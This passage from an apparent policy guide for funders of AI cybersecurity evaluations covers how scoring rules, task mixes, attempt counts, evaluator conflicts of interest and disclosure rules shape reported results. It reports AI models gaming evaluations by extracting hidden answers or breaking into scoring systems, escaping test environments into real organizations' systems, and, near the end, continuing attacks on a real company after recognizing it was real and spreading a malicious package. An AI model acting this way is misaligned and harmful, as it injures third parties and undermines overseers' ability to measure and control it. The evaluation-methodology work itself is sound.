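Finally, evaluators choose what counts as success. Mythos Preview's first ten runs on The Last Ones score 30% if only a complete takeover counts and 69% if each of the 32 steps earns credit. Requiring the attacker to go unnoticed could lower scores further, since Liu and colleagues saw models set off decoys and leave warning signs.

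The table shows how three outside interests might influence each choice. The entries are inferences from what each party sells or buys, not research findings.

| Choice | Seller of human-made attack tools | Seller of defenses | Military customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker skill | A novice who can give the model little help | An attacker with inside knowledge, which raises the score | Trained operators like its own |
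| Target | Fully patched browsers and phones, where its goods are worth most | Weakly protected companies, like its possible customers | Foreign government systems, but not the ones it uses itself |
| Tools | Few, so that buyers still need its products | A full set of attack software | The tools its own teams use, except secret ones |
| Defenses present | Strong and active | Weak ones, or its own product set up to win | The ones its adversaries use |
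| Time limit | Short | Long | Long for spying, short for an attack timed to a battle |
| Success condition | A reliable attack on the official release | A first foothold or partial progress | Lasting access without detection, or damage to a chosen system |

The seller of attack tools in the table competes with the model, so it gains if the model looks weak. A company whose attack product runs on an AI model would have the opposite incentive in most rows.

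A military customer's influence may be the hardest to notice because it affects what is tested more than it affects the score. An evaluator used to military work could build excellent tests of whether a model helps spy on a foreign ministry, but never test whether it helps a small criminal gang lock a hospital's files. The espionage tests might also fail to show whether the model has reached the developer's threshold. The Frontier Model Forum found that developers' thresholds mostly concern help for low-skilled attackers and generally don't address highly skilled, well-resourced ones.

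### How the mix of tasks can decide the result

Suppose a model solves 70% of exploit tasks, which require turning a software flaw into a working attack, but only 20% of network-intrusion tasks, which require moving through a company's machines. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the overall score reaches 50%.

Suppose a model scores 70% on exploit tasks and 20% on intrusion tasks, and safeguards apply if its overall score is at least 50%. An evaluator whose test set is 80% exploit tasks and 20% intrusion tasks reports 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60%, so the safeguards apply. Another evaluator tests the same model on 20% exploit tasks and 80% intrusion tasks and reports 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 30%, so they don't. Both evaluators report their scores honestly. The model reaches the threshold whenever exploit tasks make up at least 60% of the set.

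A funder can't infer a motive from the mix of tasks. A team of former exploit writers might choose 80% exploit tasks because those are the tasks it knows how to write. If the same team sold exploits and wanted the model to look weak, it would have a reason to choose 20%. Neither mix always gives the more cautious result. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 did better at moving through networks than at breaking into web applications, the reverse of this example.

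Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index averages a score for finding software flaws and a score for progress through an intrusion, weighting them equally. In the original ranking, Claude Mythos scored 74 and 86, so its average would fall between those numbers whatever the weights. The choice of weights matters much more for a model with one high score and one low one.

Booz Allen has an interest in alarming results. In September, the firm announced the index alongside Guile, a product that defends against autonomous AI attackers, and its report urges the United States to master AI for both offense and defense (Booz Allen, 2026). This does not show that the firm chose the weights to suit its sales, and an equal split is an obvious default. CyberScoop noted of an earlier report that Booz Allen sells AI security tools, but that the report's main conclusions matched those of independent experts.

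It is usually better not to average the scores. OpenAI's High threshold, one level below Critical, applies if a model can automate either whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. An average can hide that a model meets one of these conditions, because a very low score on one ability can offset a very high score on the other. Some other developers' thresholds concern a single ability. Amazon's is about helping a moderately skilled person find and exploit valuable new flaws, while one of Meta's is about automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. The model in the example might be close to Amazon's threshold and far from Meta's. A funder should ask for the separate scores and compare each with the relevant threshold.

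### Whether cyber tests capture real-world risk

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that even a sound score is weak evidence about harm. Risk depends on what attackers could do with a model, how often they would do it and how much damage would follow. A capability test identifies something attackers could do, but only partly shows how often they would do it. The rest depends on whether the model saves attackers money, lets them reach more victims, requires little skill or gets past defenses.

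Lukošiūtė and Swanda illustrate this with phishing. Language models write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint center saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Another group's count of phishing dropped suddenly when a free service for registering web domains shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda therefore think that writing the emails was probably never the main obstacle for scammers.

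For their main case study, on attackers who use a chatbot as an assistant, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 questions that such an attacker might ask during routine work. Three models answered at least 90% of them and were right between 33% and 55% of the time. The researchers still rated this use a moderate risk, because it sped up known techniques but did not let complete novices carry out whole attacks.

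They acknowledge the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so broad testing is useful as an early warning. This objection has since grown stronger, because it is now much harder to argue that abilities seen in tests may never matter outside them. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts how OpenAI models escaped a cyber evaluation in July 2026 and broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. But the basic criticism still holds. Estimating harm from a test score requires assumptions about attackers and victims, and an evaluator with an outside interest could choose assumptions that suit that interest.

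The test networks of 2026 address part of the criticism. Those built by Liu and colleagues include machines with no known weakness, so a model must work out where to attack, and some have antivirus software or decoys. In Zero Energy, the models had to do original security research because AISI had not built in a route for them. AISI also published the median cost of a successful attack, which was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had asked for economic figures like these. At such prices, the cost of computing would deter few criminals.

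Zero Energy is still unlike most real networks. Zorz reports that it is small, has no real users and runs entirely on its own machines, whereas most organizations rely on cloud services to manage logins. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. No test network can show how many attackers would use a model or how much damage they would do.

The thresholds described by the Frontier Model Forum instead specify a kind of attacker and a kind of harm. Most depend on whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise, or whether it can carry out a whole attack alone. The Forum admits that "significant" has no agreed meaning here. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* recommends measuring the bottleneck tasks where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. It also recommends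 making studies of people working with AI a standard part of these assessments. Such studies can compare what attackers achieve with and without the model, so they would answer Lukošiūtė and Swanda more directly than another simulated network would.

### Techniques that a test leaves out

An evaluator can also influence a result by leaving out a scenario. A former military hacker may know a way past a common security product but have a duty to keep it secret. A consultancy may have found a useful technique while working for a bank whose contract forbids reusing it. A defense ministry may not want a test to show that AI models can break the radio software it has just bought. An evaluator that hopes to keep the ministry as a client may leave that software out of the test without being asked.

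A model usually looks safer when a test leaves out an attack, because it can't score on an attack it never gets to try, and usually looks more dangerous when the test leaves out a defense, as AISI did with Credential Guard.

Omissions are harder to detect than wrong scores. Another team can find a wrong score by reading the logs or rerunning the test, but neither check will reveal a scenario that was left out. Every test also omits far more than it includes, so evaluators can nearly always give an innocent reason for an omission, such as cost or safety. CSIS points out that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce classified networks or military systems, and it wants evaluators to disclose such limits. The people most likely to notice that a secret technique is missing may also be barred from mentioning it.

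Lukošiūtė and Swanda published a table showing how many of their 100 questions cover each stage of an attack in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. None cover getting into a network or moving between machines. They explain that they favored techniques a computer could grade, and that getting in depends on the exact target. Because they published the table, readers can see that the results don't support conclusions about those two stages.

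No study appears to have measured whether ties to the offensive market change the scenarios that AI evaluators choose. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, discusses conflicts of interest among the people who build tests, but it argues from incentives. Its main concern is AI companies assessing their own models, though it also covers outside evaluators that depend on those companies for income. The research on patent examiners and credit analysts is about decisions, not test design.

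A funder could get some evidence fairly cheaply by asking several teams, some with current offensive clients and some without, to write scenarios for the same threat. Reviewers could then compare the scenarios without knowing which team wrote them. There are too few evaluators for a precise estimate, but the exercise would at least show how much competent teams differ.

### Checks to make before testing

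The funder should start with a written threat model, which describes who might attack what and how an AI model would help. CSIS gives a good list of what to include: the harm, the attacker and their existing resources, the obstacle the model removes, the resulting change in speed or required skill, the work people still have to do, and any benefit to defenders. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the threat model should state its assumptions, including which flaws are in scope.

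A threat model for hospitals might describe a criminal gang with ordinary skills and $1,000 for computing that wants to lock a regional hospital's patient records. The hospital installs updates within a month and has no security staff at night. These details settle most of the six choices and make network intrusion a large part of the mix. The funder should write the threat model itself or commission it from someone other than the evaluator, because whoever writes it largely determines the test.

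The evaluator then gives the funder a dated list of scenarios before running the model. The list includes the weight of each task, the tools, the time limits, the success conditions and the score that would count as crossing the threshold. If the list is too sensitive to share, the evaluator can instead provide a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone changed it. The evaluator should also disclose any earlier runs on similar models, because someone who already knows that a developer's models are good at exploits and bad at intrusion can commit to a list in advance and still predict the result.

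A fixed list of scenarios will need changes, because designers discover mistakes and models improve. The evaluator should be free to correct an error like Zero Energy's misconfigured router if it records the date and reason and reports the results affected. The list should also last for only one round of testing. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones in April 2026, and by December two models were solving a much harder network every time. Evaluators also need to keep the scenario details private between rounds. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that solutions to public capture-the-flag challenges leak online, although public challenges have the advantage of showing how well people perform.

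Next, the evaluator marks each stage of the attack in the threat model as tested or untested and gives a reason for each exclusion. The reason has to be specific enough for someone to check, so "out of scope" would not be enough. Liu and colleagues excluded web flaws that an attacker could find only by knowing private names in the source code, because their test assumed an attacker without the code. AISI's explanation about Credential Guard is just as clear.

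If secrecy prevents a full explanation, the evaluator can name the missing stage and state whether the reason is the law, a client's contract or a safety concern. The funder can then ask someone with the right clearance from an organization that doesn't buy attack tools to review what is missing. If nobody suitable can review it, the published result should list that stage as untested.

Finally, people with different interests should review the threat model, the scenario list and the exclusions before testing starts. For the hospital example, the reviewers could include someone who defends hospital networks and an exploit specialist with no current buyers. Before seeing the others' answers, each reviewer should write down what they would add, remove or weight differently.

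AISI had some of this variety for Zero Energy. SpecterOps helped build the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. But SpecterOps sells test networks and the Centre is part of GCHQ, so a reviewer who runs security for an ordinary company would have brought a different view. A funder should also ask where the scenarios came from, because SpecterOps offers dozens of ready-made ones, and two evaluators that bought the same set could agree without providing independent evidence.

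If reviewers still disagree about the weights after discussing them, the evaluator should publish the result under each proposed mix. For the model in the example, the evaluator would report both 60% and 30%, along with the separate scores of 70% and 20% used to calculate them.

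## Checking the reported results

After committing to its scenarios, an evaluator still has to decide how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities, how many attempts to allow, how to count successes and how to describe the total. Any of these decisions can greatly change the result even if every statement in the report is true, so a funder has to read the method as closely as the score.

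### How 5% can become 92%

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a program on each attempt. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so it has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. In 50 attempts the chance is 92%. (For a success rate p and n independent attempts, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)^n.) Two evaluators could therefore both be right if one reported that the model fails 19 times out of 20 and the other that it almost always gets in eventually.

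The 92% success rate over 50 tries is the better guide when someone is attacking a copy of a browser on their own computer, because they can try that many times without anyone noticing. The 5% rate for a single try is more relevant to attacks on a guarded company network, where the attacker may get caught after the first failure.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and it can give a badly wrong result if the 5% is an average across many tasks. A model that always solves one of 20 tasks and never solves the other 19 averages 5%, but giving it 50 attempts at each task won't raise that average. Evaluators should therefore report the success rate on each task.

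A test with few attempts can also miss an ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an earlier system, ChatGPT agent, solved one simulated-network scenario in 1 of 30 attempts after failing all 16 attempts in a previous test. A system with a true success rate of 1 in 30 would fail 16 times in a row about 58% of the time.

### Effort, scoring and comparisons

Elicitation affects scores as much as the number of attempts does. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a threshold. Many short attempts may be a better use of the tokens than one long attempt. If the 5% were the chance on a single task, 25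 independent attempts of 2 million tokens each would also use 50 million and give a 72% chance of at least one success.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that the best models can complete 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed limit can also hide how fast models are improving. Cost is a weak reason for a low limit, because AISI's average run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10. At that price, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000.

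Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If evaluators refine their prompts and tools on the tasks they later use for the test, the setup may work only on those tasks. AISI therefore uses separate tasks for refinement and testing.

Scoring rules can change how far apart two models appear. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0% and Mythos Preview scores 30% if only complete takeovers count. If each step earns credit, they score 50% and 69%.

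METR (2026) had a harder scoring problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated on METR's software tasks. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR was estimating the task length, again in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

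Cheating is even harder to score in a hacking test, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown real hacking ability without solving the task. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The choice of comparison can make the same improvement sound small or large. *GPT-5.5* (Ziegler, 2026) reports tests by XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing. Opus 4.6 missed 18% of the known flaws in XBOW's benchmark, and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. A reader could say that GPT-5.5 found about a tenth more flaws, missed 44% fewer, or had roughly double the odds of finding a flaw. Compared with GPT-5, which missed 40%, it missed 75% fewer. XBOW has a good reason to track misses, since missed flaws hurt its customers, but a reader should still work out the other figures.

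### Three accounts of GPT-5

OpenAI, Pattern Labs (the former name of Irregular) and XBOW all published results on GPT-5's hacking ability in August 2025.

OpenAI gave the model a Linux machine with common attack tools and ran each capture-the-flag challenge 16 times. It scored the challenges by pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A 5% success rate per attempt would give a pass@12 of about 46%. The main reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, did about as well as its predecessor, o3. Without hints, it also failed all five simulated-network scenarios, with 30 attempts at each.

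The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one of those scenarios twice. OpenAI says this is probably because the larger model typically made shorter attempts. If so, the larger model's score partly reflects how soon it stopped, and better elicitation might have raised it. OpenAI warned that its results were probably "lower bounds", which can show that a model has reached a threshold but can't show that it hasn't.

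OpenAI also asked Pattern Labs to test GPT-5. The system card reports that the model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs based its reassuring conclusion on the hard challenges, but a model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all four about 20% of the time. Pattern Labs also limited the model to 50 turns (rounds of action and response), but allowed 1,000 in later work with AISI. The limit probably matters less for GPT-5 than for newer models, which make better use of long runs. On its website, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) described "meaningful improvements" but still did not consider GPT-5 a dependable offensive tool.

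Eight days after OpenAI's system card came out, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported much more impressive results. XBOW put GPT-5 into its existing platform, which has attack tools designed for language models, agents that specialize in different kinds of flaw, and a central coordinator. The pass rate on XBOW's benchmark rose from 55% with a mixture of older Anthropic and Google models to 79% with GPT-5. In a short run against live websites, the new version hacked nearly twice as many targets as the old one.

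| | OpenAI | Pattern Labs | XBOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in the result | Sells the model | Works for the developer | Sells the platform it tested |
| Tasks | Capture the flag; five simulated networks | 36 challenges in evasion, network attack and exploitation | Web applications with known flaws; live websites |
| Setup | Common attack tools | Up to 50 turns, with efforts to maximize performance | Specialized tools and cooperating agents |
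| Compared with | o3 and other OpenAI models | o3 | A mixture of Anthropic and Google models |
| Conclusion | Does not establish significant cyber risk | Limited help to a moderately skilled attacker | Much more capable inside XBOW's platform |

Tools and method could explain the whole difference between OpenAI's and XBOW's results. The two companies used different tasks, tools and comparison models, and de Moor and Ziegler state that they don't dispute OpenAI's assessment. With so many differences, nobody can tell from these accounts whether either company's interest affected its results.

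XBOW's benchmark comparison is also narrower than its title suggests. XBOW kept the platform the same and changed the model, which is a fair way to measure how much GPT-5 improved the platform. XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 on the same tasks without the platform to measure how much the platform improved GPT-5's performance. The title's "doubling" fits the results on live websites better than those on the benchmark, where the pass rate rose by 44%. A commercial interest could affect this kind of choice, although people without one also put their best number in the title.

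A funder could measure how much the model and the platform each contributed by testing an older model and GPT-5 on the same tasks, each with ordinary tools and with XBOW's platform. If XBOW's staff and an unconnected team both ran all four tests under the same written instructions, any consistent difference between their results would reflect who ran them. That difference could come from skill rather than a conflict of interest, so the funder would need several teams of each kind.

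### A government institute and a company test Mythos Preview

AISI and XBOW both tested Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and both found a large improvement over earlier models. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them.

*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes XBOW's tests of Mythos on web applications with known flaws. The model had 80 actions to find a flaw and demonstrate an exploit. It missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both models could read the source code.

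How Mythos Preview compared with GPT-5.5 depended on what XBOW measured. Mythos Preview's lead was modest when XBOW counted actions, but looked much larger when XBOW measured the odds of success for a given number of output tokens. When XBOW adjusted for estimated cost, Mythos Preview was no longer the best choice. XBOW deserves credit for publishing all of these comparisons, since any one alone would have been misleading.

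The two organizations drew different practical lessons. AISI recommended basic security measures and pointed readers to Cyber Essentials, a government scheme. Ziegler concluded that the model needs the right supporting tools, and offered a demonstration of XBOW's product. Each recommendation suits the organization that made it, but the tests were different enough to explain why the recommendations differ. AISI's test began inside a network and measured how far the model could get, while XBOW's required the model to prove that a particular website flaw was exploitable.

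XBOW also has experimental support for its conclusion. Removing access to the live website hurt performance more than removing the source code, even though the code alone was enough to find every flaw. Ziegler calls live access "the XBOW value proposition". But XBOW built its agents to attack live sites, so a team that specializes in reading code might get a different result.

Some of XBOW's findings were unflattering to Anthropic, which had given it early access. Mythos Preview correctly judged whether a script was safe to run 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6, and it tended to exaggerate the practical importance of the flaws it found. This is some evidence that XBOW wasn't simply trying to please Anthropic. But the finding about exaggeration also suits XBOW's commercial interests, because it creates demand for companies like XBOW that check a model's findings.

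Other security vendors agreed that the models work best alongside experienced researchers, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Their agreement is weaker evidence because some of them sell that kind of help. Epoch AI, a research group, cites a more useful source, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model didn't find entirely new classes of flaw. Mozilla was working with Anthropic, but as a software maker it mainly wants flaws in its own software found and fixed.

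The model version also matters, but ten attempts per version are too few to show how much. AISI recorded 3 complete takeovers of The Last Ones by the earlier version (95% confidence interval roughly 7% to 65%) and 6 by the newer one (26% to 88%). The difference on that network could therefore be due to chance, though only the newer version also completed Cooling Tower.

### What drug and device studies show about sponsors

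Medicine has much better evidence on whether interests affect findings. For Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The review covers more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

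*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 independently funded studies were favorable, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would be.

The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98), although only six papers measured this. Standard checks for bias did not explain the more favorable findings, so a study can pass those checks and still favor its sponsor.

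Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the ways that Lundh and colleagues think this could happen. Most have a close equivalent in AI evaluation:

- Sponsors can influence the question and the design of a study. An evaluator does this through the scenario mix and the baseline.
- They can influence how researchers conduct the study, as an evaluator can by putting more or less effort into elicitation.
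- They can influence the analysis. An evaluator has similar freedom over partial credit, cheating and the number of attempts.
- They can report favorable results selectively or put "spin" on the conclusion. An evaluator can do both, especially when outsiders can't see the other runs.

The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI evaluators. A drug company nearly always wants its product to look good, whereas an evaluator's interests may favor a high score, a low score or neither. The sponsors in the review also made the products under study, so the closest parallel is a developer paying for a test of its own model. A military customer that pays the evaluator for other work has a less direct influence, which the review did not measure. Companies may also sponsor studies they already expect to succeed, in which case some of the difference would not be bias.

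Not every comparison in medicine finds inflated results in industry-sponsored studies. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, and found larger effects in the studies without industry money. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached favorable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others, though that difference could be chance. A reader who looked only at the conclusions would have wrongly thought that the industry-sponsored studies found larger effects.

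### Do reputation and repeat testing keep evaluators honest?

An evaluator that invented scores would be taking a serious risk, because its business depends on its reputation and others will test the same models. Evaluators might argue that this makes concern about their reports unnecessary, and there is some support for that argument. XBOW published a very different assessment of GPT-5 eight days after OpenAI published its own. AISI and Irregular changed their methods after finding that typical limits were too low, and they published the evidence. METR reported all three of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol when it could have chosen one.

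But evaluators mostly damage their reputations by making false statements, and they can influence a result without making any. OpenAI and XBOW reached very different results on GPT-5, yet neither had to retract anything, because both could be right about what they tested.

Repeating a test also requires access to the model and the tasks. XBOW could challenge OpenAI's account because it could use GPT-5, but a lot of evaluation involves unreleased models and private tasks. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review. It also warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on nonpublic information.

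Two evaluators can also agree because they made the same mistake. If both had used the low token limits that were common before AISI and Irregular's study, the second test would have confirmed a score that was too low. If the model changed between tests, as Mythos Preview did, a different score doesn't show that the first evaluator was wrong.

Repeat testing is therefore a good safeguard only if the second team has the same version of the model and the same tasks, and tries both the original settings and others. The evaluator's contract can provide for this testing. The second team should also have different customers from the first, since XBOW's challenge to OpenAI was useful but XBOW had a stake in the outcome.

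### What to demand in a report

The best available checklist is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts and presented in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). It has 28 criteria for reporting dangerous capability evaluations, and a reviewer gives a report a full point, half a point or nothing on each.

STREAM was written for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be relatively straightforward to extend to cybersecurity. Most of the criteria do transfer easily. Tests of long attacks by AI agents need some additions, which the table includes.

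| What a cyber report should include | What STREAM already asks for |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and which safeguards were active | Both |
| Prompts, tools, and token, turn and time limits, with scores at several limits | Elicitation methods and resource limits; results under other test conditions, if the evaluator tried any |
| Attempts and successes for each task, with confidence intervals | The number of runs, summary scores and a measure of uncertainty |
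| Full and partial scores, and the score with cheating counted each way | The scoring method, but no specific rule on cheating |
| The baseline and the reason for choosing it | A human baseline, or an explanation and another comparison |
| The result that would have changed the conclusion, recorded before the test | What could have changed it, and whether the evaluator registered this in advance |
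| Disagreements about what the results mean | Notable disagreements and uncertainties |
| The evaluator's ties, including offensive customers, and who could change the report | Affiliations of some question writers and graders, but no general disclosure of conflicts |

The system card's account of Pattern Labs' work gives the 50-turn limit and the number of challenges at each level of difficulty, both of which help a reader judge the result. But it states only that the model ran "multiple times" on each challenge and that the elicitation techniques were meant to maximize its capabilities. By STREAM's standards, a reader would also need the number of runs and a list of the techniques.

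The last row of the table shows the biggest gap for a funder worried about offensive markets. STREAM mentions conflicts of interest only in sample text about graders. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, but its explanation focuses on their relationship with the model's developer or deployer. An evaluator could therefore follow it without mentioning an exploit buyer. The funder should attach the list of ties it has already collected, with confidential names replaced by descriptions.

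A detailed report mainly helps if someone uses the details, since a complete report can still describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues point out that STREAM grades reporting, not the quality of the evaluation or the safety of the model. Openness also doesn't necessarily remove a sponsor's influence. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the industry sponsor in about 90% of trials whose full protocol was available and 84% of those whose protocol wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

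One cheap way to check an evaluator's conclusion is to give a reviewer the methods and results without it. The reviewer writes their own conclusion, and the funder compares the two. If the evaluator writes "limited assistance" and the reviewer writes "no reliable evidence on hard targets", the funder should ask the evaluator to justify its wording before acting on it.

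## Controlling what evaluators learn and what they disclose

Much of what an evaluator learns never appears in its report. During a test, its staff may learn how capable an unreleased model is, collect working attacks on other companies' software, or discover that a model has accidentally broken into a real company's systems. A funder needs separate rules for each of these and for the test's findings, because different people benefit from keeping each one secret.

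| Information | Who gains from silence | Who gains from publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Early knowledge of a model | The developer, which protects its secrets; any client or investor the evaluator tips off | Defenders, who get time to prepare; rival developers |
| Flaws in other people's software | Exploit sellers, and agencies that want to get into the software | The software's users, once a fix exists; sellers of defenses |
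| Accidents during tests | The evaluator and the developer | The organizations harmed; other evaluators with the same weakness |
| The findings | A developer with an alarming result; a military customer that wants the capability to itself | Governments and the public; sellers of defenses, if the result is alarming |

Evaluators are often right to withhold what they learn. A maintainer needs time to fix a flaw, and a developer can reasonably keep its training methods secret. Withholding becomes a problem when whoever decides how long it lasts also profits from the delay.

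### Early knowledge of a model

A broker who knew that a widely available model would soon find browser flaws in a day or two could sell its stock of exploits before prices fell. Investors could use this kind of knowledge too. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared in early December as investors tried to make sense of warnings about AI and encryption. It doesn't report any insider trading, but a week's notice of those warnings would have been valuable.

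Outsiders can also steal this knowledge from an evaluator. Louise Marie Hurel, Elijah Glantz and Daniel Cuthbert examined this risk in a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, drawing on three workshops with 39 experts. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the researchers found no common system for giving evaluators access to a model, managing their credentials or revoking access, so evaluators may keep access indefinitely after a test ends. The report's Access-Risk Matrix sets out what each level of access exposes. Even low-level access lets an attacker scout the system, and permission to change a model's internals could let an attacker corrupt its behavior undetected. The headline's "riddled" is probably too strong, because workshops can identify bad practices but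 can't show how common they are.

METR (2026) reports two security incidents on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key for public models and used up a lot of credits. In May, attackers probed its infrastructure and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information and treats both incidents as near misses. An evaluator that also sells exploits would be a more tempting target, because a single break-in could yield both the exploits and access to unreleased models.

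### Selling a flaw or reporting it

Cyber tests can uncover zero-days as a by-product. OpenAI and Irregular withheld the names of the products that GPT-6 Astra broke into while maintainers fixed the flaws. This is normal in coordinated disclosure, where the finder tells the software's maintainer first, publishes after an agreed time, and earns credit and sometimes a bounty. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, normally gives maintainers 90 days. Meta has a similar policy for flaws it finds in other companies' software, which aims to get them fixed promptly and inform the people affected.

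A broker may pay much more, on the understanding that the maintainer doesn't find out. Most of this trade is private, but some buyers have announced their top prices:

| Date | Buyer | Highest advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Zerodium, a broker | $2.5 million for Android phones; $2 million for iPhones |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero, a Russian broker | $20 million for iPhones or Android phones |
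| April 2024 | Crowdfense, a broker | $7 million for iPhones; $5 million for Android phones; $3.5 million for the Safari browser; $3 million for Chrome |
| October 2025 | Apple, for flaws in its own products | $2 million, before bonuses |

These prices are maximums for complete, reliable attacks, and brokers also get publicity from advertising huge sums. The sale in DeSombre Bernsen's example is much smaller, at $100,000. Even so, one by-product of a test could be worth more than the fee for running it.

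Staff can sell software flaws even if their employer wouldn't. According to the US Justice Department, a former general manager at a US defense contractor pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing at least eight exploit components, which he had sold to a Russian broker. An evaluator should therefore log the name of anyone who copies an exploit, including senior staff.

### How governments decide whether to keep a flaw

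A government that learns of a software flaw can report it or keep it for spying and military operations. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new, nonpublic flaw submits it to a board that includes the NSA, the CIA and the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury. The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence, military or police work against how many people use the software and how badly an attacker could hurt them. The NSA runs the board's secretariat.

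The charter allows for agreements with private and foreign partners that restrict what the government can disclose. An agency that buys an exploit under a nondisclosure agreement may therefore be unable to report the flaw, even if the board would have preferred to. An evaluator that sells a flaw to a broker can't assume that a government customer will later get it fixed.

In November 2018, GCHQ published the British process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws. The process presumes that disclosure is in the national interest. Technical experts from the intelligence agencies consider each flaw, and harder cases go to a board whose chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre. Both weigh whether a fix is possible, how much an operation needs the flaw and what risk it poses to users, and they review the flaws kept secret at least once a year. The Centre, which handles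 defence, has a strong influence on this process, but it is part of GCHQ, as are the people who want to use the flaws.

The US intelligence director's office reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that it had kept after an earlier review. The government doesn't publish how many flaws it still holds, so outsiders can't work out what share it discloses.

The case for keeping a software flaw secret depends on nobody else finding it. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. Capable AI models have probably raised that rate since then. The case for secrecy is unusually weak for flaws found in AI evaluations, because anyone with a similar model and the same software could find them too.

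Neither process binds a private evaluator, so the funder has to set its own rule.

### How tests in Irregular's environment reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic responded by searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real organizations. The six runs made up three incidents, all in capture-the-flag tests that used Irregular's environment:

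- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company whose web domain had the same name. It attacked the company in four separate runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognized that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.
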